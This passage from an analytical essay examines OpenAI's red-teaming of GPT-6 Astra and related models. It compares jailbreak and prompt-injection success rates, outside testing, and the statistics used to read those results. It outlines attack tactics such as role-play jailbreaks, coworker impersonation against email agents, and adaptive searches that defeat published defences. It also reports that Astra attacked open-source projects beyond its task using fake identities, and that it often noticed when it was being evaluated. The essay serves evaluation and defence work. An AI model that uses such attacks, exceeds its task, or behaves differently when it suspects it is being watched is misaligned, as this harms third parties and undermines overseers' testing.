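| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

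Some of the very large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra comes from how OpenAI obtained the prompts. Suppose two models each resist 90% of an attacker's prompts, and their weaknesses are unrelated. The attacker writes 1,000 prompts, and 100 of them beat the older model. On a test made up of those 100 prompts, the older model scores 0% and the newer model scores about 90%, even though it is no more robust.

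Real jailbreaks often work on several related models, which reduces this effect. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, saying low scores for the older models are expected and don't represent their performance in ordinary use.

Another biology test in the card, with prompts from synthetic data, red-teaming and real conversations, suggests how much the choice of prompts matters. On its severe cases, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe answer 94.3% of the time and Astra 99.8%. Sol's score on severe biology cases drops to 10.3% in the other test, while Astra's barely changes. Astra does better on both, so the improvement is probably real, but neither test alone shows how large it is.

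Comparing the three GPT-6 models with each other is fairer, because the attackers were told to beat older models. Astra is the most robust of the three, scoring 4 to 17 percentage points above the next best model, depending on the category. Luna beats GPT-6 Sol on cybersecurity, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well.

Two days before publishing the card, OpenAI announced that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI didn't mention in the announcement that attacker models had written the prompts to beat earlier models. Someone who read only the announcement could easily conclude that Sol complied with about four in ten jailbreaks of any kind.

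### What the held-out attacker adds

Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had held out of training. This partly answers the objection to the GPT-5.6 results, which came from testing the model against the attacker that had helped train it.

OpenAI publishes only a combined score for the two halves, but a lower limit for the held-out half is easy to calculate. If Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attackers, its score on the held-out half would be

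2 × 91.5% − 100% = 83%

for cybersecurity. If it refused fewer of the familiar prompts, its held-out score must be higher. The same calculation gives at least 94.6% for high-risk biology. Astra's training therefore carried over to prompts from an attacker it had not trained against.

How well Astra's resistance carried over to the held-out attacker depends on how much that attacker differed from the ones used in training, and OpenAI doesn't describe it. If both kinds of attacker often used the same tactic, such as asking the model to play a grandmother reading forbidden text aloud, holding one out of training would make little difference. Separate scores for prompts from the training attackers and the held-out attacker would help, since a large drop on the held-out prompts would suggest that Astra had learned the training attackers' usual tactics.

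### Attackers that respond to Astra's own answers

OpenAI also ran its adaptive multi-turn jailbreak test, which a model fails if it gives harmful help in any of the attacker's allowed attempts. Small differences in robustness therefore have large effects on the score. If attempts are independent, a model that withstands 99% of them passes a 50-attempt test about 61% of the time, compared with 22% for a model that withstands 97%.

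OpenAI found that Astra did better against these attackers than earlier models did. OpenAI calls this promising evidence that robustness generalises, because it had held the attackers out of training and they were "quite different" from the ones used in training.

Adaptive attacks also give better evidence than the fixed test because they target each model's own weaknesses. A saved prompt that worked against GPT-5.6 Sol may fail against Astra because of a detail that an adaptive attacker could quickly fix.

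However, the attackers came from OpenAI's internal red-teaming exercises, so their strategies may still be better suited to older models than to Astra. OpenAI also decided for itself that these attackers were different enough from the ones it used in training. An adaptive attacker built by another organisation, without knowledge of OpenAI's training, would be a stronger test.

### Prompt injection, inside and outside OpenAI

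OpenAI trained Astra to resist prompt injection by scaling up the method it had used with GPT-Red, then tested the model with GPT-Red's automated attacks. Gray Swan separately tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from its contests in early 2026. These attacks covered coding, computer use and other tools, and were designed to make the agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money.

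| Test | What the percentage measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, indirect injection | Successful attacks per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

OpenAI reports the first row as defender success rates of 96.23% and 99.79%. Astra's defender success rate for direct injection was 99.99%, and OpenAI considers that test saturated.

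Astra was more robust than Sol in both tests, but the size of the improvement differed. In OpenAI's test, the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18. If Gray Swan's 15 attempts were independent, its figures would correspond to success rates of about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a drop by a factor of about 3.5. This conversion is rough, but the difference between the two factors is too large to ignore.

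The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's test resembles Astra's training more closely. Gray Swan's attacks may also be harder, since it selected them from contests. But the comparison with Sol could favor Astra, because Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled and OpenAI doesn't specify whether Sol had its own.

Gray Swan's result is the better guide to the risk from attackers whom OpenAI did not train against. An 8.5% chance of being hijacked within 15 attempts is a major improvement, but still about 1 in 12. The figure may also understate the risk from a determined attacker, because the attacks predate Astra's release and were not tailored to its defences.

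### Dots: no successes for GPT-Red, some for people

On 29 September, OpenAI added results for dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. A dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and it follows up on work through email, Slack and text messages. Because it reads new messages without waiting for a request, strangers have many opportunities to attack it.

OpenAI used an internal version of GPT-Red to attack dots by email, and told the model the task and the rules for when a dot must ask for confirmation. In the first experiment, each of 100 dots received 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In the second experiment, GPT-Red kept revising a single email in response to what the dot did. It failed in all 100 sequences, a total of 2,638 attempts.

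These results are impressive, but with no successes in 100 independent sequences, the true success rate per sequence could still be as high as 3%.

Human red-teamers also found weaknesses, though OpenAI doesn't say whether they tested before or after the other tests. They impersonated coworkers and posed as online marketplaces or other agents. Hidden instructions, malicious attachments and attempts to send data to outside addresses generally failed. But the testers found problems in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested.

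OpenAI says it is still working on known vulnerabilities. It released dots anyway because the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several services. The attacks were also often difficult to reproduce.

The difference between the human and automated results may come from the set-up rather than skill. GPT-Red could only send emails, and in the second experiment each new version went to a dot that had no memory of the previous ones. A person could establish a false identity in one place and exploit it in another. An automated attacker might have done the same if OpenAI had allowed it.

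### Searching for jailbreaks of the whole system

OpenAI also attacked Astra together with its classifiers and monitors, in three ways.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeat jailbreaks from earlier testing | No material regressions, and no qualifying exploits from known cyber jailbreaks |
| Vary established attacks systematically | No successful exploits on the benchmark |
| Search for new kinds of jailbreak | Additional jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits |

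OpenAI measured success on ExploitBench, the test based on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra scores 100% when it tries, so lack of ability can't explain a failed attack. But the benchmark covers only one kind of hacking, and OpenAI doesn't define a "qualifying" exploit. ExploitBench records 16 steps towards full control of the program, and an attack that completed only some of them might not qualify.

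The first two methods show that OpenAI's repairs held up against old attacks and variations on them. The third better indicates what a new attacker might find, and it succeeded. OpenAI added mitigations and continues to test them.

OpenAI gives much less detail about these new jailbreaks than it did about the best one for GPT-5.6, for which it published success rates before and after the fix. For Astra, it doesn't report how many new jailbreaks it found, whether any were universal, or how well they worked before the mitigations. It also reports no new jailbreaks of the biological safeguards, which could mean that the search found none or that OpenAI chose not to describe them.

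OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published the same day as the card, presents the new rounds of automated red-teaming as a way to validate Astra's improvements. It does not mention that these rounds also found jailbreaks.

### Privileged access and 200,000 GPU-hours

Much of this internal testing used Astra's private reasoning and the wording of its safeguard policies, which an ordinary attacker cannot see. OpenAI points out that such access makes jailbreaks easier to find, so the new jailbreaks are weaker evidence that outsiders would succeed. For the same reason, the failed attacks are stronger evidence of robustness than they would be if the attackers had lacked that access.

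OpenAI estimates that one measured portion of the automated testing used 200,000 A100e GPU-hours. This counts only the computing Astra used to respond to the attacks and excludes the attacker models and any models that helped them.

The figure for GPT-5.6 was over 700,000 GPU-hours, but that doesn't mean OpenAI searched Astra less thoroughly. OpenAI didn't say whether the earlier total included the attackers, and the earlier search had no privileged access. OpenAI says newer attackers such as GPT-Red find more with the same computing. This is plausible and, if true, makes GPU-hours even less useful for measuring how thoroughly a model was tested. Publishing the number of distinct jailbreaks found per thousand GPU-hours, counted the same way for each model, would be much more informative.

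### Four private organisations find no qualifying jailbreak

As with GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four unnamed private organisations grey-box access. They attacked the safeguards by hand and with automation, and could see which stage of the safeguard stack had blocked a request.

OpenAI judged the outside testers' jailbreaks in two steps. It first checked how much prohibited help a jailbreak unlocked, then how much it reduced the model's abilities. For cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI used a small part of ExploitBench as a quick screen and the full benchmark to rate severity. None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

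This is a better result than for GPT-5.6, when OpenAI had to mitigate findings from private testers. How much better is unclear, because OpenAI doesn't state how long the testers had or how many lesser jailbreaks they submitted. A jailbreak that reliably produced convincing phishing emails could fail the ExploitBench test and still be useful to criminals.

OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that helped with exploits, so the outside testers' failure can't mean that none existed during the testing period. The testers may have attacked the system after OpenAI had fixed these jailbreaks, or they may have needed access to Astra's reasoning. The jailbreaks OpenAI found also might not have met the severity criteria.

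Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Such a system could eventually make results from different developers comparable.

An attacker could gain much of what a jailbreak offers by stealing the account of a vetted security worker. In its normal configuration, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks in OpenAI's tests that asked for a demonstration exploit. With Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted workers, it completed 92%. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model and requires individual Daybreak Blue members to use stronger account security, but testing the model with prompts can't show whether that protection works.

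### SecureBio's test of the biological safeguards

SecureBio used a test called BioTIER to check whether the safeguards refused dangerous biology requests and allowed harmless ones.

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests SecureBio thought the model should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed, of harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra's safeguards let through about half as many of the dangerous requests as Sol's did, but they blocked nearly five times as many harmless ones. A test with only dangerous requests would not have shown this drawback for legitimate researchers. OpenAI reports a small increase in unnecessary refusals in its own biology tests.

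Astra refused 82.9% of SecureBio's requests with safeguards on, but over 97% of the biology jailbreaks in OpenAI's fixed test with safeguards off, even though jailbreaks should be harder to refuse than ordinary requests. The difference is probably because SecureBio and OpenAI disagree about which requests are dangerous, so OpenAI's policy may permit some of the answers that SecureBio counts as failures. SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that answers that aren't refusals can vary a lot in risk.

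This is a useful independent check on what OpenAI allows and what it refuses. But it measures how the system handles a set of requests, not how long the safeguards would withstand an expert who kept trying to get around them.

### The missing test by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, so repeating those tests would have been the most useful outside check on Astra. OpenAI reports no such test in the card or its September updates. The institute may have tested the safeguards privately, but the card contains no evidence that Astra would have done better than GPT-5.6.

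The institute examined Astra's alignment and how easily people could monitor its reasoning. In simulated hacking challenges, Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects that were not part of its task, for example by using fake identities to get malicious code accepted. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

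Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out such attacks. Astra is also much better than Sol at resisting jailbreaks. A model can therefore get better at refusing users' harmful requests while becoming more likely to cause a kind of harm that no user requested, and jailbreak tests measure only the refusals.

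### Later GPT-6 models

GPT-6 Sol and Luna share Astra's types of training data and are more robust than their predecessors, but OpenAI gave them the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models. The UK institute had repeatedly broken those safeguards, although OpenAI had since worked on fixes. OpenAI's September appendix on the two models includes no new campaign to jailbreak the full system. OpenAI considers both models less capable than Astra at hacking, which makes this easier to justify.

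OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) updated the results for those two models on 7 October, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Both documents have sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection.

OpenAI decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what it had done. Jain did not cite weak resistance to jailbreaks as a reason.

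OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers new versions of Astra and Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A newer, more capable model had therefore lost, during development, some of the gains that OpenAI reported in September.

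Changing which requests a model refuses is also different from making its refusals harder to defeat. If a model keeps revealing its pancake recipe, a developer can tell it to refuse questions about waffles and batter as well. This leaves an attacker fewer harmless-looking questions to start from, but it also inconveniences cooks with ordinary questions, and a good enough jailbreak may still work. thezvi praised OpenAI for reporting the decline plainly but judged that it had only partly mitigated the problem.

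In the UK institute's test of hacking ability, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute used versions without the public models' cyber guardrails. The result shows what an attacker could gain from a jailbreak, but not how hard it would be to find one.

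Attack tests on these models may also be getting harder to interpret. Apollo Research tested the first GPT-6 Astra for deception and found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model refuses more readily when it suspects a test, real attackers who disguise their requests as ordinary work may succeed more often than the attacks in the tests do. OpenAI could check this by comparing jailbreak success rates between conversations where the model mentions a test and those where it doesn't.

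## What each kind of red-teaming is used to show

OpenAI has drawn conclusions about its models from attacks by outside experts, by automated tools and by attacker models it trained. The table compares eleven of these tests.

| Test | Attacker | Target | Measure | OpenAI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | More than 100 outside people | Successive versions, then the app | Problems found, no success rate | Which problems needed safeguards and new tests |
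| o1-preview | Outside organisations' automated tools | The model | Share of attacks resisted | Robustness is still a challenge |
| Atlas | OpenAI's trained attacker | The browser agent | New strategies found, no success rate | Automation finds weaknesses early, but the problem may never go away |
| GPT-5, prompt injection | Gray Swan's automated platform | The model | Success within ten attempts | State of the art |
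| GPT-5.5, cybersecurity | UK AI Security Institute | Model and safeguards | Hours needed for a universal jailbreak | Safeguards sufficient after further changes |
| GPT-5.6, automated search | OpenAI's search programs and attacker models | Model and safeguards | Hacking tasks solved with the best jailbreak | New mitigations stop that jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6, outside testing | UK AI Security Institute, with inside access | Model and safeguards | Universal jailbreaks found in each round | Reported jailbreaks need fixing, and testing must continue |
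| GPT-5.6, prompt injection | GPT-Red | The model | Successes per query | Its most robust model so far |
| GPT-6 Astra, fixed jailbreaks | Saved prompts from attacker models | The model | Share refused | Robustness training works |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompt injection | Saved attacks from Gray Swan's contests | Model with safeguards | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | More robust than GPT-5.6 Sol |
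| GPT-6 Astra, outside jailbreaks | Four private organisations, by hand and with automation | Model and safeguards | Jailbreaks severe enough to qualify | None found |

### Breadth, volume and independence

OpenAI's 2024 papers suggest a division of labour in which people bring varied expertise and notice new risks, automation generates many attacks, and outsiders make the assessment independent. The system cards only partly follow this pattern.

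Human testers did the most to uncover new risks in the early tests. Besides the voice imitation in GPT-4o, Ahmad and colleagues describe red-teamers who got past DALL-E's ban on sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. From GPT-5 onwards, OpenAI gave many of its human testers a specific goal, such as finding a universal jailbreak in biology. A tester with that goal is stress-testing a safeguard and will rarely find a harm that OpenAI hasn't already listed.

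OpenAI still used outside expertise to extend the list. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote four scenarios about new kinds of biological threat, consulted independent experts on them, and shared the material with selected outside organisations. This work led to six new test tasks. When red-teamers attempted them, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts. The experts mainly helped decide what to test, before anyone attacked the model.

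Of the kinds of red-teaming, automation best fits its assigned role, which is testing at scale. Microsoft's million conversations with GPT-5 and the 16,600 attack emails sent to dots would have been impractical to write by hand. But OpenAI also credits automation with finding new kinds of attack, reporting that the automated attacker used on Atlas found strategies its human testers had missed.

An independent experiment gives some reason to doubt the Atlas claim. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search for prompt injections. The attacks included encodings, foreign languages, poems and fake system logs, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. They checked the attacks only quickly, and their attacker had no special training, so the claim could still be true. OpenAI would need to publish examples to settle it.

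Outside testing departs most clearly from the pattern because some of it is automated, though people often assume it is done by humans. Gray Swan attacked GPT-5 with an automated platform, and the private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 and Astra combined manual and automated methods.

Outside testing isn't always fully independent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that the UK institute used to test its jailbreak. This made the result hard to dispute, because the model gave answers that OpenAI prohibits. But the test couldn't reveal dangerous requests that OpenAI had left off its list. SecureBio chose its own requests for Astra and found a much higher failure rate than OpenAI's own biology tests did.

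OpenAI set the severity criteria for Astra's four private testers and published the result without naming the organisations. Readers can judge a test's independence better if they know who chose the requests, who graded the answers and who decided what to publish.

### People compared with automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues provide the best independent comparison of the two kinds of attacker. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

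They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the same prompt-injection scenarios. In the search, one model rewrote earlier attacks and another scored the results from 1 to 10. The search then built on the most promising attempts, and it could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios beaten |
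|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried every scenario | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |

The search did better than the other two people who tried every scenario. Nasr and colleagues warn that the comparison is imperfect. Many people attacked each scenario separately, while the search had only one run, and its results vary a lot from run to run. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others.

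OpenAI's experiment with GPT-Red appears to show the opposite, since GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers counted human successes. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as beaten if anyone succeeded, whereas OpenAI's 13% appears to be an average. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of beating a scenario, their average success rate would be 1%, but the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be over 99%.

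The automated attackers also differed, since GPT-Red had gone through a very large training run and the search used Gemini 2.5 Pro without further training. People's lead in the 2025 contest may therefore have shrunk or disappeared. Neither experiment gave people and machines the same feedback and number of attempts, so neither shows which is better at attacking a model.

Nasr and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that practising on the target helps. A standard fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. The search, which could revise its attacks, succeeded in 75% of cases, and each success typically took about 58 queries.

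They also measured how much it helps an attacker to know the details of a defence. One defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the model takes the same actions again, MELON classifies them as caused by hidden instructions. Against an open model with this defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time when given no information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time when given every detail.

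This is relevant to OpenAI's point that the UK institute had access that real attackers lack. Inside knowledge clearly helped against MELON, but most attacks worked without it. GPT-5.6's safeguards are very different from MELON, so the result can't be used to estimate how much longer an outsider would need to find one of the institute's jailbreaks.

### From an average to repeated attempts

OpenAI reports that 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect prompt-injection queries succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had that chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be

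1 − (1 − 0.0377)^15 ≈ 44%.

Gray Swan's test of the same model gave 27.0% for 15 attempts. One possible reason for the difference is that successes cluster in some scenarios. Suppose a tester makes 15 attempts in each of 100 scenarios, and 57 of the 1,500 attempts succeed, or 3.8%. The tester beats 57 scenarios if each success comes in a different one, but only 4 if the successes are packed into as few scenarios as possible.

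More generally, if the average success rate is *p*, the share of scenarios beaten at least once in *n* attempts is between *p* and *np*, however the attempts depend on one another. Applying these bounds to both models shows that clustering can't be the whole explanation.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's average success rate per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Possible range for 15 attempts at that average | 3.8% to 57% | 0.2% to 3.2% |
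| Estimate for 15 independent attempts | 44% | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan's measurement for 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Gray Swan's figure for Sol falls within the possible range, but its figure for Astra is well above that range. Clustering can't turn an average of 0.21% into 8.5%. A fixed correction wouldn't help, because the formula overestimates Gray Swan's result for Sol and underestimates the one for Astra.

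The two tests use different scenarios and attacks. GPT-Red writes new attacks, and OpenAI's average includes its failed experiments. GPT-Red may also make more queries in scenarios where it keeps failing, which would lower the average. Gray Swan starts with 1,810 attacks selected from contests and averages the results over different types of harmful behaviour.

Working backwards from the 15-attempt figure to a per-attempt rate is no more reliable. A 27.0% chance of success within 15 attempts is compatible with an average success rate anywhere from 1.8% to 27% per attempt. The rate is 1.8% if the attacker never succeeds twice in the same scenario, and 27% if every attempt works in some scenarios and none works in the others.

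A successful attack can also matter when the average success rate is very low. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, one defence repeated the user's request after any untrusted text. Participants found a working attack against GPT-5 Mini with this defence and medium reasoning, although only 0.2% of submissions succeeded.

Gray Swan reports results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts, so no conversion is needed. OpenAI could do the same for GPT-Red by publishing the share of scenarios in which it has succeeded after 1, 15 and 100 queries.

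### From no successes to safety

When every attack fails, a simple statistical rule gives an upper limit on the true success rate. If each attack has an independent probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

This is called the rule of three. For example, after 300 failed attacks, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%.

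GPT-Red sent 16,600 attack emails to 100 dots, and none succeeded. The upper limit on the success rate depends heavily on what counts as one trial. If all the emails were independent trials, the limit would be 0.018%. If attacks on the same dot tended to succeed or fail together, it would be safer to count each dot as one trial, and the limit would be 3%. Even 3% may be too low, because the same attacker model wrote all the emails.

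Four private organisations found no qualifying jailbreak of Astra, but the limit calculated from their results is almost useless. If we count each organisation as one trial, the exact formula gives a limit of 53%, so we can't rule out that half of all similar organisations would succeed. Counting each attempt as a trial would give a much lower limit, but OpenAI doesn't publish the number of attempts, and attempts by the same team are far from independent.

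The rule also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. After 1,000 failed attempts with one kind of attack, a tester can estimate the chance that the next attempt of that kind will succeed, but not the chance that a different kind will. An adaptive attacker looks for other weaknesses and may learn from each failure, so the chance of success can rise as the attack continues.

The rule can fail badly, and GPT-5 Mini is an example. The fixed attack never succeeded against it. If Nasr and colleagues ran that attack on the same 80 test cases they used for their adaptive search, the rule would give an upper limit of about 4% on the success rate. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases.

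The same problem applies to the 0% success rate that OpenAI reported for its best jailbreak of GPT-5.6 after the repairs. If OpenAI tested that jailbreak on all 1,507 CyberGym tasks, it probably works on fewer than 0.2% of similar tasks. That estimate doesn't cover other jailbreaks, such as those the UK institute found.

In the Astra card's alignment chapter, OpenAI cautions that finding no attacks on a decoy target doesn't show that the model would respect every boundary in real use. In the chapter on jailbreaks, it acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. Nasr and colleagues argue that tests can never prove a defence robust, and that a good test is a serious but failed attempt to break it.

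### From computing power to coverage

OpenAI reported over 700,000 A100e GPU-hours of automated red-teaming for GPT-5.6 and 200,000 for Astra, but the two figures don't measure the same thing.

| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Testing included | The search for universal jailbreaks | One measured portion of the testing |
| Computing included | Total for the search, with no breakdown | Only the responses of the model under attack |
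| Attackers' access | Not stated in the card, though OpenAI's launch post calls the search "black-box" | Astra's private reasoning and the safeguard policies |

If the attackers and their helper models used twice as much computing as Astra did, the total for that portion would be 600,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI doesn't publish the figure, so the actual total could be much higher or lower.

The totals wouldn't be comparable even if GPU-hours were counted the same way. If one model uses four times as much computing per answer as another, the same number of GPU-hours allows only a quarter as many attempts.

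More attempts don't necessarily cover more kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, although it could make 800. They expected several separate searches to work better than one longer search. Two developers could therefore use the same amount of computing and find very different numbers of weaknesses.

The overlap between separate searches would be more informative. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 jailbreaks and another finds 15, with 5 in common. The second team found a quarter of the first team's jailbreaks, so we can estimate that its 15 are a quarter of all that exist, for a total of 15 × 4 = 60. Together the teams found 30, leaving about 30 undiscovered.

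This estimate would probably be too low, because both teams are likely to find the easiest jailbreaks. It would still give some evidence about coverage, which a total of GPU-hours doesn't. OpenAI had four private organisations attack GPT-5.6 during the same period, so it may already have the data for this comparison.

Hours of human red-teaming are just as hard to interpret. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's figure of more than 9,000 hours for GPT-5, while SC Media reports that a company spokesperson gave a figure of about 5,000. The lower number may cover only part of the work, since OpenAI later gave a similar figure for its biological safeguards alone. SC Media also reports that at least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken GPT-5 despite the red-teaming.

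### Criticism of the cards and OpenAI's reasons

CyberScoop also quotes Sarah Bird, who leads responsible AI products at Microsoft, as saying that Microsoft's red-teamers rated GPT-5 among the safest models OpenAI had made. This is consistent with the reported jailbreaks, because a model can be safer than its predecessors and still be fairly easy to break. OpenAI's cards contain many comparisons of this kind, and readers can easily mistake a better ranking for evidence that a model is safe enough.

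The blogger thezvi called the tests in the GPT-5.5 card "pretty thin" and doubted that they would detect new alignment problems or dangerous capabilities. The blogger relied more on an overall impression of the model, including other people's reactions to it, and proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic and ideally Google each run every test that any of them runs.

Shared tests would make it much easier to compare models from different companies, but a shared set of fixed attack prompts would soon become a training target. Sharing attacker models or holding joint contests would work better, because the attacks could change with each new model.

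Nasr and colleagues criticise fixed tests more directly, arguing that small sets of known attacks create a false sense of security and that defences with near-zero failure rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break. One defence they studied was a model trained to resist prompt injection. Its creators reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed test, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

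Two of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. Two months after the paper came out, OpenAI still used only known attacks for the prompt-injection tests in the GPT-5.2 card, though it warned readers about their limits. It has since added adaptive jailbreak tests and GPT-Red's attacks, and it dropped the old prompt-injection tests from the Astra card. These changes address much of the criticism, although the attackers in those tests are still mostly OpenAI's own.

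In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI gives reasons for some of the remaining gaps: human red-teaming takes a long time to design and run, and it can't produce enough varied attacks for training. These are good reasons to use automation in training, but they don't justify leaving people out of the final tests. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies keep using human attackers and tell them exactly how the defences work.

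OpenAI also withholds information that could help attackers, but that doesn't explain why it often omits the number of attempts or the grader's error rate.

### What the cards often leave out

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose which versions they tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions. A card could include all of this without letting readers judge how hard the model was to break. OpenAI has published most of the missing kinds of information at least once, but not consistently.

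| What readers need | Where OpenAI gives it, at least in part | Where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | GPT-Red's emails to dots | The private organisations' attacks on Astra |
| How the tester chose the scenarios | Astra's fixed jailbreak test, with prompts aimed at older models | The selection of Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks |
| Grader error | GPT-5.2's jailbreak test, where OpenAI blamed the grader for some failures | Error rates for the adaptive jailbreak tests |
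| Overlap with training | GPT-5.2's prompt-injection tests, drawn from training data | GPT-Red's results in the GPT-5.6 card |
| Unfixed findings | GPT-5, with one complete jailbreak still awaiting a patch | The number of known weaknesses in dots at release |

Grader error becomes more important as models improve. If a grader wrongly counts a share *f* of failed attacks as successes and misses a share *m* of real successes, a true success rate of *p* produces a measured rate of

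*q* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

OpenAI reports a 0.21% success rate for indirect injection against Astra. If the grader mislabeled 1 in 500 failed attacks as successes, the measured rate would be 0.2% even if no attack ever worked. Graders can often check these attacks reliably, so the real error rate may be much lower, but OpenAI doesn't publish it. If the grader instead missed a third of the successes and raised no false alarms, the true success rate would be about 0.3%.

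Nasr and colleagues checked by hand the automated attacks scored as successful, because their attacker sometimes exploited the scoring. In one case, it learned to repeat a target phrase many times, which raised its score without showing that the defence had failed. Checking successes removes false alarms, but a developer would also need to check a sample of the attacks marked as failures to find successes the grader missed.

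A confidence interval doesn't account for a faulty grader or for attack methods missing from the test. For Astra's fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for the refusal rate, which covers only the chance variation that comes from using a limited number of prompts.

Overlap with training data can also affect scores on the benchmarks OpenAI uses to judge a jailbreak's severity. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the software flaw it had been given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled from training. OpenAI warns that such knowledge may inflate the model's scores. A jailbreak could therefore score well on ExploitBench partly because it lets the model recall old attacks, which is less dangerous than helping it develop new ones.

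Information about unfixed findings would probably be the easiest to add. OpenAI says that throughout testing it tracked the private organisations' findings on Astra and whether each had been fixed. It also asks those testers to submit complete records of their attacks so that it can reproduce them. It could publish how many weaknesses of each severity remained open on release day without revealing how any of them worked.
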